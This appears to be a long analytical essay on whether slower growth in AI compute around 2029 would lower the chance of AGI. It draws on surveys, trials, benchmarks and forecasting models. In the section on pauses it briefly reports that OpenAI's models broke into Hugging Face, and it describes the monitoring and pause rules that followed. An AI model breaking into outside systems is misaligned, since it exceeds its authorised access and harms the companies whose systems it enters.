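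The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers are the closest available test of how AI progresses when compute grows more slowly. If compute is essential, they should fall further behind each year. Most of the best downloadable models are Chinese, and Ivanov's trend for downloadable models is 13.3 ECI points a year, compared with Epoch AI's 16.6 for the overall frontier. At those rates, the gap would widen by about 3.3 points a year.

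Whether that supports the dependence premise depends on how fast Chinese developers' compute grew. If the leading American labs' compute grew fourfold a year, proportionality implies that developers whose compute grew threefold would improve at 80 per cent of the American pace. Developers limited to twofold growth would improve by only about eight points a year, so 13.3 points would count against the premise. The published accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai could supply two of the missing growth rates.

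Chinese progress may make a compute ceiling look less harmful than it would be, because Chinese developers can read American research and train on the outputs of American models, so they benefit from compute that other companies used. They can also rent chips abroad. If a slowdown affected everyone, developers would have no leader to copy. The most useful evidence would be original methods from Chinese labs that American labs later adopted.

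### What would count as a falling return

Progress can slow because compute is growing more slowly, even if each tenfold increase adds as much capability as before. To tell whether compute has become less useful, a forecaster has to divide the growth in capability by the growth in compute, both measured in orders of magnitude. Between 2024 and 2026, when a leading lab's compute grew about fourfold a year, each tenfold increase came with a 32-fold longer time horizon, or about 28 points on the ECI. These figures include the gains from algorithmic progress over the same period, so they don't isolate the effect of compute.

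A reasonable definition of a falling return is a drop to half those values, measured in orders of magnitude, that lasts two years. The table shows the readings for different rates of compute growth.

| Yearly growth in a lab's compute | Time-horizon doubling, same return | Time-horizon doubling, half the return | ECI points a year, same return | ECI points a year, half the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
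| Fourfold | 4 months | 8 months | 17 | 8 |
| Threefold | 5 months | 10 months | 13 | 7 |
| Twofold | 8 months | 16 months | 8 | 4 |
| 1.5-fold | 14 months | 27 months | 5 | 2 |

An eight-month doubling time would thus be a bad sign for AI developers if compute were growing fourfold a year, but it would match the scaling-window argument's prediction if growth had dropped to twofold. If time horizons still doubled every four months with compute growing only twofold, the return would have doubled, which would cast doubt on the dependence premise. The compute figures should predate the time-horizon figures by enough to allow for the delay before new chips affect released models.

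If the return fell to half its 2024–2026 level, it would be close to what it was before reasoning models arrived. That would suggest that the boost from reinforcement learning had ended, but not that scaling had stopped working. To count as evidence, the drop should appear on both measures and at more than one lab, using tests that the best models haven't saturated.

Comparing models within a same-generation family would then help to identify the cause. If ten times the training compute still made time horizons at least 2.8 times as long, extra compute would be working as well as it did for Llama and Qwen, and the weakness would lie in the search for better algorithms. If the largest models gained well below that amount, even with enough data for their size, extra training compute would be producing smaller gains.

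## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

By the early 2030s, AI developers may be short of researchers as well as chips. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, but Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, expects growth in the research workforce to slow once talent starts to run out. Progress past the compute ceiling would then depend on whether AI can make up for the slower growth in researchers and get more out of each experiment.

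Developers already use AI throughout their research, but experts disagree about what this means. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe some observers who expect full automation and others who see an ordinary extension of existing tools. The data so far can't settle the disagreement, because most of it is about coding, much less is about judgement, and very little is about the speed of algorithmic progress.

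### Staff surveys and randomised trials

Anthropic has surveyed its employees about how much AI speeds up their coding. Todd reports that their answers rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, doubling about every four months. Surveys are quick to repeat and reach people who use the newest models. But respondents have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR has found that such guesses can be quite unreliable.

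Randomised trials can measure AI's effect on developers' speed without relying on guesses. In the trials that METR (2026) describes, experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects. METR then chose at random whether they could use AI for each task and compared the times. In early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. A second trial, which began that August, covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4 per cent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero.

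METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting jobs that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. This problem will get worse as AI improves, so there may never be a good randomised check on Anthropic's fourfold figure.

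Even an accurate measure of speed-up can overstate AI's contribution to research. Developers told METR that they attempt different kinds of tasks when they have AI agents. Someone who builds ten small tools in a day, each of which would have taken a week without AI and not been worth the time, can truthfully report a huge speed-up while adding little to the research.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

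AI wrote 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent a year later and then 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. If writing code were the main obstacle to progress, Google's AI research should have sped up noticeably.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. AI was automating parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, and that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

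Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to disagree. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

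Both accounts could be true. New ideas get harder to find, so a lab needs more and more research effort to stay on a steady trend. AI could be supplying much of that extra effort without raising progress above the trend. The interview also linked self-improvement to faster launches, but a lab can release models more often without making faster progress overall. The October finding deserves more weight on whether progress has accelerated because it compares the lab with its own past, though it can't show what would have happened without AI.

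The evidence about other labs is different. OpenAI says its most powerful internal model can do the work of a human intern. METR thinks progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. The labs may really differ, or these assessments may measure different things.

### Why faster coding need not mean faster research

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing and debugging code, and the other 20 choosing experiments, waiting for them to run, interpreting the results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding takes five hours and the week's work takes 25, so the researcher is 1.6 times as productive. If AI makes coding 20 times as fast, the coding takes one hour, but the researcher is still only 1.9 times as productive. Even if coding took no time, productivity would only double, because the other work would still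 take 20 hours.

In general, if coding is a share s of the work and AI makes it u times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/u)

Under this formula, Anthropic's figures are consistent with each other. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the doubling, as METR suggests, it has made research about 1.8 times as fast. A fourfold coding speed-up would have the same effect if coding were about 60 per cent of the work. This consistency doesn't confirm either figure, since nobody has published coding's true share of the work.

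The formula may underestimate the speedup, because researchers can reorganise their work. When code takes little time to write, they can test ideas that used to be too laborious, or build tools that speed up the half of the week they don't spend coding. But once coding is very fast, most further gains have to come from the rest of the job, especially deciding which experiments to run.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

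*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that skill separately from coding. It gave AI models eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining or fine-tuning an existing model. The models could only describe experiments and draw conclusions from the results. The same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran all the code for every model. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours.

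Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem was the benchmark. The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025; before that, it had doubled every 14 months. If the result carried over to a lab's real research, and AI chose all the lab's experiments, a multiplier of 2.3 would equal about two years of compute growth at 1.5-fold a year.

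Several findings suggest that it may not carry over fully. The models' final scores, regardless of how much compute they used, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So most of the recent gains have been in reaching good results sooner rather than in reaching better ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, but it matters because researchers at the frontier often have to work without a clear score.

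The models also invented no new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official submissions and found that all of them tuned, combined or modified known methods. All the human submissions did the same, so the problems may have offered little scope or time for invention. Unlike the best humans, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a small improvement was just noise.

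TasteVal gives models their problems, but researchers also have to choose what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The figures are rough because the test used only 92 pairs of proposals, but they suggest that AI was better at running a research project than at choosing one.

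### Can research labour replace experiments?

Even excellent AI researchers would need compute to test their ideas. Economists often describe this kind of dependence with a formula in which two inputs substitute imperfectly for each other. Forethought applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight α is set at one half, so at first a small percentage increase in compute helps as much as the same increase in labour. The important number is ρ, because if it is below zero, the scarcer input limits progress, and adding labour alone can't raise the speed above a maximum.

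The table shows how many times faster progress becomes when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

Epoch AI has argued that ρ could be about −0.4, a figure economists estimated for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate for AI research. If −0.4 is right for AI research, unlimited AI labour would make progress less than six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas got harder to find.

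Forethought replies that manufacturing is a poor guide because the estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also reflect the effect of adding more workers rather than cleverer ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best, their median answer was six times. That alone is slightly above the maximum speed-up for a ρ of −0.4. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments on the same chips.

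A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are really informative, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of them. Forethought points out that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is a good reply, but recent progress at Anthropic isn't further evidence for it, because Anthropic kept most of its 2026 training runs small while its total compute grew quickly, so it could probably run more near-frontier experiments than before.

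Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that AI will raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware. As the table shows, observations in the next few years will do little to narrow these estimates. Ten times the labour would speed up progress 2.4-fold if Epoch AI's figure is right and about threefold if Forethought's is. Nobody can measure algorithmic progress precisely enough to distinguish the two.

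In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which Jaffe and Sherburn summarise, Tom Cunningham and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress can sustain itself only if research effort rises by about 17 per cent for each point that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The uplift that labs report implies a rise of only about 9 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn add the benefit of better-chosen experiments, which closes the gap under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, but only if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress doesn't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

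### What each side predicts when compute growth slows

Suppose growth in a lab's research compute falls from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year. If experiments are the only limit on algorithmic progress, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model, progress should slow in proportion, from threefold to about 1.4-fold a year. If labour can replace experiments, progress should hold steady or speed up.

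| Algorithmic progress a year | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with 2026 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 29% | Experiments limit research |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 61% | Labour has replaced the lost experiments |
| 8-fold | 12-fold | 100% | Labour has also replaced the lost growth in training compute |

To keep up the full pace, algorithms would have to improve eightfold a year, about 1.9 times today's speed measured in orders of magnitude. That is well below the maximum of 5.7 times that follows from Epoch AI's figure for ρ. So even if Epoch AI is right that compute will prevent an explosion in AI software, AI could still make up for the slowdown in compute, at least for a while. The scaling-window argument requires a much weaker form of self-improvement than the one Forethought and Epoch AI disagree about.

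With a ρ of −0.4, a lab would need about 4.5 times its current labour to make algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast. It would then need more labour every year, and each addition would help less as progress approached the maximum. On the sceptics' assumptions, then, progress might hold steady at first with AI's help and later slow, so one year of steady progress after the ceiling wouldn't show that AI can sustain it.

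### Dated readings for 2027–2029

The AI Futures Project estimates that AI has made coders at AI companies about twice as productive and, if the trend continues, will make them 20 times as productive in 2028. Todd reports that, in the group's model, a 20-fold increase would be enough to noticeably accelerate overall AI progress.

If the two figures apply to the ends of 2026 and 2028, the coding speed-up slightly more than triples each year. The table extends that rate to 2029. Anthropic's staff already report twice the AI Futures Project's estimate, so one column shows what surveys would find if that ratio held.

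| End of year | Coding speed-up | Survey answer | Research speed-up if coding is half the work | Research speed-up if coding is 80% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2027 | 6 | 13 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| 2028 | 20 | 40 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 2029 | 63 | 126 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The projected speed-up could occur without accelerating research much. If coding is half the work, nearly all the benefit arrives by the end of 2028, and the next threefold gain adds almost nothing. Even if coding is 80 per cent of the work, making it 20 times faster would have slightly less effect than the 4.5-fold increase in labour calculated above. Hiring might make up the difference; otherwise, AI would also have to get better at the rest of the work.

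Survey answers below about 6 at the end of 2027 would mean that the trend had stalled. High answers would be weaker evidence because such answers are so unreliable, so it would help to compare them with Google DeepMind's figure for human involvement, which is that people steer or contribute to 88 per cent of code changes. If coding is 20 times as fast, a person has three minutes for a task that used to take an hour. That is hard to reconcile with so much human involvement, so the share should have fallen a long way by the end of 2028.

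TasteVal should give a clear result sooner. If the multiplier keeps doubling every three months from Opus 5.5's 2.3 in September 2026, it will be about 74 at the end of 2027, and a model would need only half an hour of computing to match an expert's 40 hours. If it doubles every five months, the slow end of the estimated range, it will be about 18. At its pace before December 2025, it would be about 5. A high multiplier would matter most if final scores had also started to rise faster.

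When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into the AI Futures Project's model, with the parameters of its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at choosing experiments, and that what works on one chip also works across a whole lab.

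Evidence on the model's central claim should be available by the end of 2029. If coders are 20 times as productive in 2028 and compute keeps growing as fast as before, but the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises no faster in 2029 than its recent 17 points a year, then a 20-fold coding speed-up isn't enough to accelerate progress.

### The decisive reading

If algorithmic progress held steady or sped up while compute for experiments grew more slowly, that would settle most of this question. Surveys and benchmarks measure the inputs to research, whereas this would measure its output under the conditions that the scaling-window argument is about.

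The closest available measurement is METR's *Q* (August 2026), a study of whether the public rate of discovery changed around January 2026. The rate clearly rose in computer security. The developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities by early August, compared with 6 in all of 2025. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency. One was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. People have used AI heavily in that contest, yet METR counted only five contributions credited to AI, and they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

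That is evidence for the sceptics, because the contest resembles what AI labs do, but it isn't decisive. Labs may be making similar discoveries faster and keeping them secret, and Anthropic has deliberately limited how much Claude Fable 5 will help outsiders with frontier AI development. The study also ended before the autumn's models came out.

The labs' internal data would provide a better measurement. Each year, a lab could report how much compute it needs to reach a fixed level of capability and how much it used for experiments in total. If the compute needed kept falling threefold a year for two years after growth in experiment compute had slowed to 1.5-fold a year, experiments would not be the limit that Whitfill and colleagues assume. As with the similar test on time horizons, the lab would have to rule out a new method from human researchers as the cause.

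If compute growth slows in 2029, as Todd expects, this reading won't be available until about 2031. It could come earlier at a lab that moved chips from research to serving customers. A lab could also run the test deliberately by giving randomly chosen research teams half their usual compute and as many AI agents as they want. If those teams kept up with the other teams for a year, that would be good evidence that AI labour can replace experiments, at least within a single team.

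## How forecasters should update if compute growth slows before AGI

If growth in compute slows in 2029 and nobody has built AGI by the end of 2030, the scaling-window argument implies that AGI will probably take much longer. How much longer a forecaster should expect it to take depends on their earlier beliefs about how much compute AGI needs, and on why growth slowed.

### Ruling out the fast scenario

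Todd's article for 80,000 Hours offers rough probabilities for three scenarios. The fast one, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, gets 40 per cent. A medium scenario, in which this happens before 2036, gets 30 per cent. The remaining 30 per cent covers everything else, including a long scenario in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. If the fast scenario fails to happen, the chance of the medium one becomes

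30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50 per cent

An even chance by 2036 is hard to describe as "probably much later". It doesn't imply much of a fall in the yearly chance. A 40 per cent chance between October 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 14 per cent a year, and an even chance over the following six years is about 11 per cent a year. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2030 instead, the yearly chance rises slightly, from 11 per cent to 13.

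Yet Todd writes that the annual probability falls substantially after the window. The two claims are compatible if most of the fall comes after 2036. In the medium scenario, progress starts to slow around 2029, but AI is already close to automating coding and still does so in the early 2030s.

These scenarios have no exact dates and describe transformative AI, which could arrive before AGI. The probabilities also assume no major pause, and Todd says they could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Moving 25 points from the medium scenario to the last group would cut the even chance to 8 per cent, and moving 25 points the other way would raise it to 92 per cent. Todd's figures are useful for planning, but forecasters can't use them to decide what to believe in 2031.

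### A yearly chance that follows compute

A forecaster can instead start with the growth of effective compute and calculate the yearly chance from it. The following example uses three assumptions:

- AGI needs up to 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best systems of late 2026 had, and every level in that range is equally likely.
- Effective compute grows 12-fold a year for four years, until the end of 2030, and 2.4-fold a year after that.
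- AGI arrives as soon as developers reach the required level.

Todd estimates that effective compute grew about 300,000-fold, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The range covers a little over two jumps of that size. The slower rate could come from training compute growing 1.5-fold a year and algorithms improving 1.6-fold. Progress that used to take two years would then take 5.7 years, within Todd's range of five to seven.

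Twelvefold growth covers 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. The chance that AGI arrives during the four fast years is therefore

4 × 1.08 ÷ 12 ≈ 36 per cent

If it doesn't, 7.7 orders of magnitude remain. Growth of 2.4-fold covers 0.38 of them in 2031, so the chance of AGI that year is

0.38 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 5 per cent

Had the fast growth continued, it would have been 1.08 ÷ 7.7, or 14 per cent.

By the end of 2030, the lower levels of compute have turned out not to be enough for AGI, so the chance that each remaining order of magnitude will produce it rises from 8 per cent to 13 per cent. But after 2030 developers cover only about a third as many orders of magnitude each year, so the yearly chance of AGI falls from 12 per cent in 2030 to 5 per cent in 2031. AGI has a 25 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2035, compared with 70 per cent if the fast growth had continued, and the cumulative chance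 doesn't reach 50 per cent until early 2041.

The choice of 12 orders of magnitude is only a guess, and the results depend heavily on it.

| Range, in orders of magnitude | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Chance in 2031, slow growth | Chance in 2031, fast growth | Even odds after a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 72% | 23% | 64% | 2033 |
| 8 | 54% | 10% | 29% | 2035 |
| 12 | 36% | 5% | 14% | 2041 |
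| 16 | 27% | 3% | 9% | 2046 |
| 20 | 22% | 2% | 7% | 2051 |

In every row, the slowdown cuts the chance for 2031 by about 65 per cent. That proportion depends only on the two growth rates, so people who disagree about how hard AGI is can still agree on it. But someone who thinks AGI is within six orders of magnitude of compute should expect it soon even after a slowdown. The slowdown implies "much later" only for people who think AGI could take far more compute than that.

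The growth rate before the slowdown matters less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) that effective compute was growing about 16-fold a year. Using this figure raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 from 36 to only 40 per cent.

The example is flawed because it treats AGI as certain once developers reach the top of the range. As a result, the yearly chance rises again, to about 10 per cent in 2041, although nothing about the research has changed. A forecaster could set aside 20 per cent for the possibility that AGI needs more than 12 orders of magnitude, or something that compute can't supply. The chance by the end of 2030 then falls to 29 per cent, and the chance in 2031 to a little under 4 per cent.

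### Counting failed trials

Davidson's 2021 paper avoids assuming any upper limit. Davidson asks what someone should believe who knew only how much effort had gone into AI since the field began in 1956, and that nobody had built AGI yet. If p is the chance that the first trial succeeds, then after n failures the chance that the next one succeeds is

1 ÷ (n + 1/p)

This generalises Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace's version sets p at one half, which would have implied a 91 per cent chance of AGI within the field's first ten years. Davidson prefers a p of about 1 in 300 when each trial is a calendar year, based on how long other ambitious technologies took and how rarely inventions transform work.

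On that basis, the chance of AGI in 2031, after 74 years without it, would be 1 in 374, or 0.27 per cent. Four more years without AGI would hardly have changed that figure, and a slowdown in compute wouldn't change it at all, because each year counts as one trial however many chips developers buy.

The result is different if a trial is a 1 per cent increase in the compute behind the largest system. A tenfold increase then contains 231 trials. Davidson derives the first-trial probability from the one for calendar years, by comparing how much researchers and compute each contribute to progress. His central assumptions imply roughly 1 in 6,300. Training runs up to Grok 4 amount to about 4,800 failed trials, and a year of fourfold growth adds 139 more, so the chance of AGI in such a year is

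139 ÷ (139 + 4,800 + 6,300) ≈ 1.2 per cent

Davidson also considers a later starting point of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly what a human brain performs in two weeks. Earlier failures then don't count as evidence, since nobody had enough compute to succeed. This version assigns a 50% chance to AGI arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed during evolution, estimated at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

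The table applies these versions to fourfold growth in training compute until the end of 2030, followed by either the same growth or 1.5-fold.

| Method | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2031, fast growth | Chance in 2031, slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, counting years | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Davidson, counting compute since 1956 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Davidson, counting compute above 10²¹ FLOP | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
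| Example with 12 orders of magnitude | 9% | 14% | 5% |

Both compute versions support the scaling-window argument's claim that a slowdown in compute growth sharply cuts the yearly chance of AGI. Counting years, the method closest to the common assumption that AGI is about as likely in one five-year period as in the next, doesn't support that claim.

Davidson's own probabilities are much lower than those in the example. In 2021, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4 per cent when counting years, 15 per cent when counting compute and 8 per cent overall, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 per cent. He deliberately left out evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, and listed this among the method's weaknesses. At the time, he thought the omission made near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026, it probably makes them too low, because the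 method counts a system that solves open problems in mathematics as another failed trial. The method is therefore more useful for estimating how much a slowdown should lower the yearly chance of AGI than for estimating the chance itself.

### How close AI came, and what compute still buys

If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, forecasters will still know much more about how close it is. Suppose AI can by then do most of a laboratory's coding and run long projects with little supervision, and a forecaster concludes that AGI is at most three orders of magnitude away. Even with slow growth, the chance of AGI in the following year would be 0.38 ÷ 3, or about 13 per cent. That is nearly as high as it would be if compute had kept growing fast and the forecaster had learned nothing about how close AI was to AGI.

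If AI in 2031 is still poor at long, badly specified work, the forecaster might decide that AGI could take another 12 orders of magnitude of compute. The yearly chance of AGI would then be about 3 per cent. So the capability of the best systems can change the forecast as much as the slowdown does.

Falling returns to compute have a similar effect. If each tenfold increase in effective compute brings half the improvement it used to, the remaining 7.7 orders of magnitude become more than 15, and the yearly chance of AGI drops from 5 per cent to about 2.5. A forecaster should make this change only if capability has grown more slowly than the growth of compute would explain, to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

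### The delay before slower compute shows

AI progress won't slow as soon as compute growth does. In a reply to Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, Greenblatt estimated that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress wouldn't be obviously much slower until about 2031 or 2032. He repeated the estimate of a two-to-three-year lag in the article for Redwood Research, where he referred back to the earlier discussion.

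Greenblatt gives two main reasons. Developers need time to learn how to use a much larger cluster, including building the infrastructure, finding enough data and avoiding errors that ruin a training run, so they would still be learning to use their newest hardware after growth had slowed. Researchers would also keep finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips for some time before the returns diminished. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to fall to half its speed, partly because they would use what they had more carefully.

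The example above already includes a two-year delay, because Todd expects compute growth to slow from 2029 but fast growth in effective compute lasts until the end of 2030. The length of the delay makes a large difference.

| Delay | Fast growth ends | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | End of 2028 | 18% |
| Two years | End of 2030 | 36% |
| Three years | End of 2031 | 45% |

Someone who lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of AGI as soon as chip sales slowed in 2029 would be acting too early, because 2029 and 2030 could be among the most likely years for it to arrive.

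The delay also gives supporters of the argument two excuses. If AGI arrives in 2032, they can say that developers were still benefiting from the chips of 2028. If progress stays fast in 2031, they can say that the slowdown hasn't reached the models yet. Both explanations are reasonable with a delay of three years, but not if supporters lengthen the delay whenever they need to fit the evidence.

### Why the cause of the slowdown matters

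The cause of a slowdown, which the calculations so far have ignored, can be evidence about how far away AGI is, and it affects how long the slowdown will last. The table continues the example from the end of 2030. The orders of magnitude left are illustrative judgements, and the chances follow from them.

| Cause | Orders of magnitude left | Yearly growth in effective compute | Chance of AGI in the first year | Afterwards |
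|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories at full capacity | 6 | 2.4-fold | 6% | Low until factories expand faster |
| Investors disappointed with AI | 12 | 2-fold | 2.5% | Recovers only if results improve |
| War over Taiwan | 7.7 | 1.5-fold | 2% | Rises as replacement factories open |
| Legal halt or agreed pause | 7.7 | None | Near zero | About 14% once fast growth resumes |

According to the scaling-window argument, compute growth will slow because of a physical limit. If chip makers are selling everything they can produce when it slows, customers must want more AI than the factories can supply, which suggests that the systems are valuable and perhaps not far from AGI. A slowdown caused by a physical limit would therefore be the clearest confirmation of the ceiling premise, and also mild evidence that AGI will come soon afterwards.

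If compute growth slows because investors are disappointed, they are probably reacting to AI that can't do enough useful work. The forecaster should then lower the probability of AGI by about 2030 twice, once for the slower compute growth and once because AGI appears further away than the forecaster had thought. A recession could reduce investment by the same amount without being evidence that AI is less capable than expected, in which case only the first reduction applies.

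Investors who wait for the returns on one round before funding the next, as in Epoch AI's lead-time model, would slow compute growth even if every result were good. Such a slowdown would be little evidence of how far away AGI is, and investors could speed up funding again after a strong result.

A war over Taiwan would slow compute growth for reasons outside the AI industry. Todd reports that in February 2025, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 25 per cent chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030. Developers could keep working with the chips they already had, and Todd thinks factories in the United States might restore supply within a couple of years. Governments at war might also spend far more on AI. A forecaster should therefore lower the chance of AGI for a few years but keep the same estimate of how much progress AGI still requires. A regulatory crackdown calls for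 the same update. Todd thinks it could cause a long delay but probably not a permanent one, because AI's military and economic advantages are so large.

Compute growth could slow for more than one reason at once. If chip sales slowed for a year while factories were running at full capacity, and a war then began in 2030, the slowdown before the war would still be evidence for a ceiling. Forecasters should therefore judge the periods before and after the war began separately.

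### Pauses and agreements to go slower

In August 2026, after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had deliberately paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes new rules under which monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they must pause the training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

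OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at every developer, which they didn't, they would have lowered effective compute by less than 20 per cent. In the example, that would reduce the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 by about 0.6 percentage points.

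An agreement between developers could cause a longer slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the leading companies have signed a joint letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. Anthropic says its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that led OpenAI to pause. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in late November and proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

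OpenAI suggests defining those limits by the text-prediction loss described earlier. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, said that developers could easily game this measure and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which improves models without lowering the loss much. If Kaplan is right, such an agreement might slow progress on one measure of AI while overall capability kept rising.

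A deliberate halt can't test the scaling-window argument, because the argument is about what happens when people try to scale as fast as they can. If developers stop at an agreed limit in 2029, nobody learns whether factories could have supplied more chips or whether more chips would have led to AGI. The halt also wouldn't count as a failed attempt in Davidson's sense, since nobody would be trying.

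An agreement that limited capability but not chip purchases could produce misleading evidence. Compute would keep growing while test scores levelled off, as would also happen if returns to compute had collapsed. Developers would also accumulate chips during the halt, and if their compute doubled each year for two years, they would resume with four times as much. Using all of it would cover 0.6 orders of magnitude almost at once, which in the example carries an 8 per cent chance of AGI. So the yearly chance could be higher just after a halt than before it.

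When scoring forecasts, it makes sense to leave out the time developers spend halted. A three-year halt beginning in 2029 would move a forecast for 2035 to 2038. If growth slows because of a commercial choice, such as using more chips to serve customers, the forecast date shouldn't move, because companies make such choices all the time and forecasters ought to allow for them.

### What published forecasts imply

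The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) suggests that most experts don't already expect the yearly chance of AGI to fall after about 2030. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

AGI here meant a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters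 gave a median of 2047.

Multiplying the expert figures by 80 per cent gives a 20 per cent chance by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The implied yearly chance is a little under 2 per cent until 2039 and a little over 2.5 per cent after that, so it rises when, according to the scaling-window argument, it should be low. This reading is rough because combining medians can hide individual experts who expect the yearly chance to peak before 2030, and the survey's earliest date is 2039.

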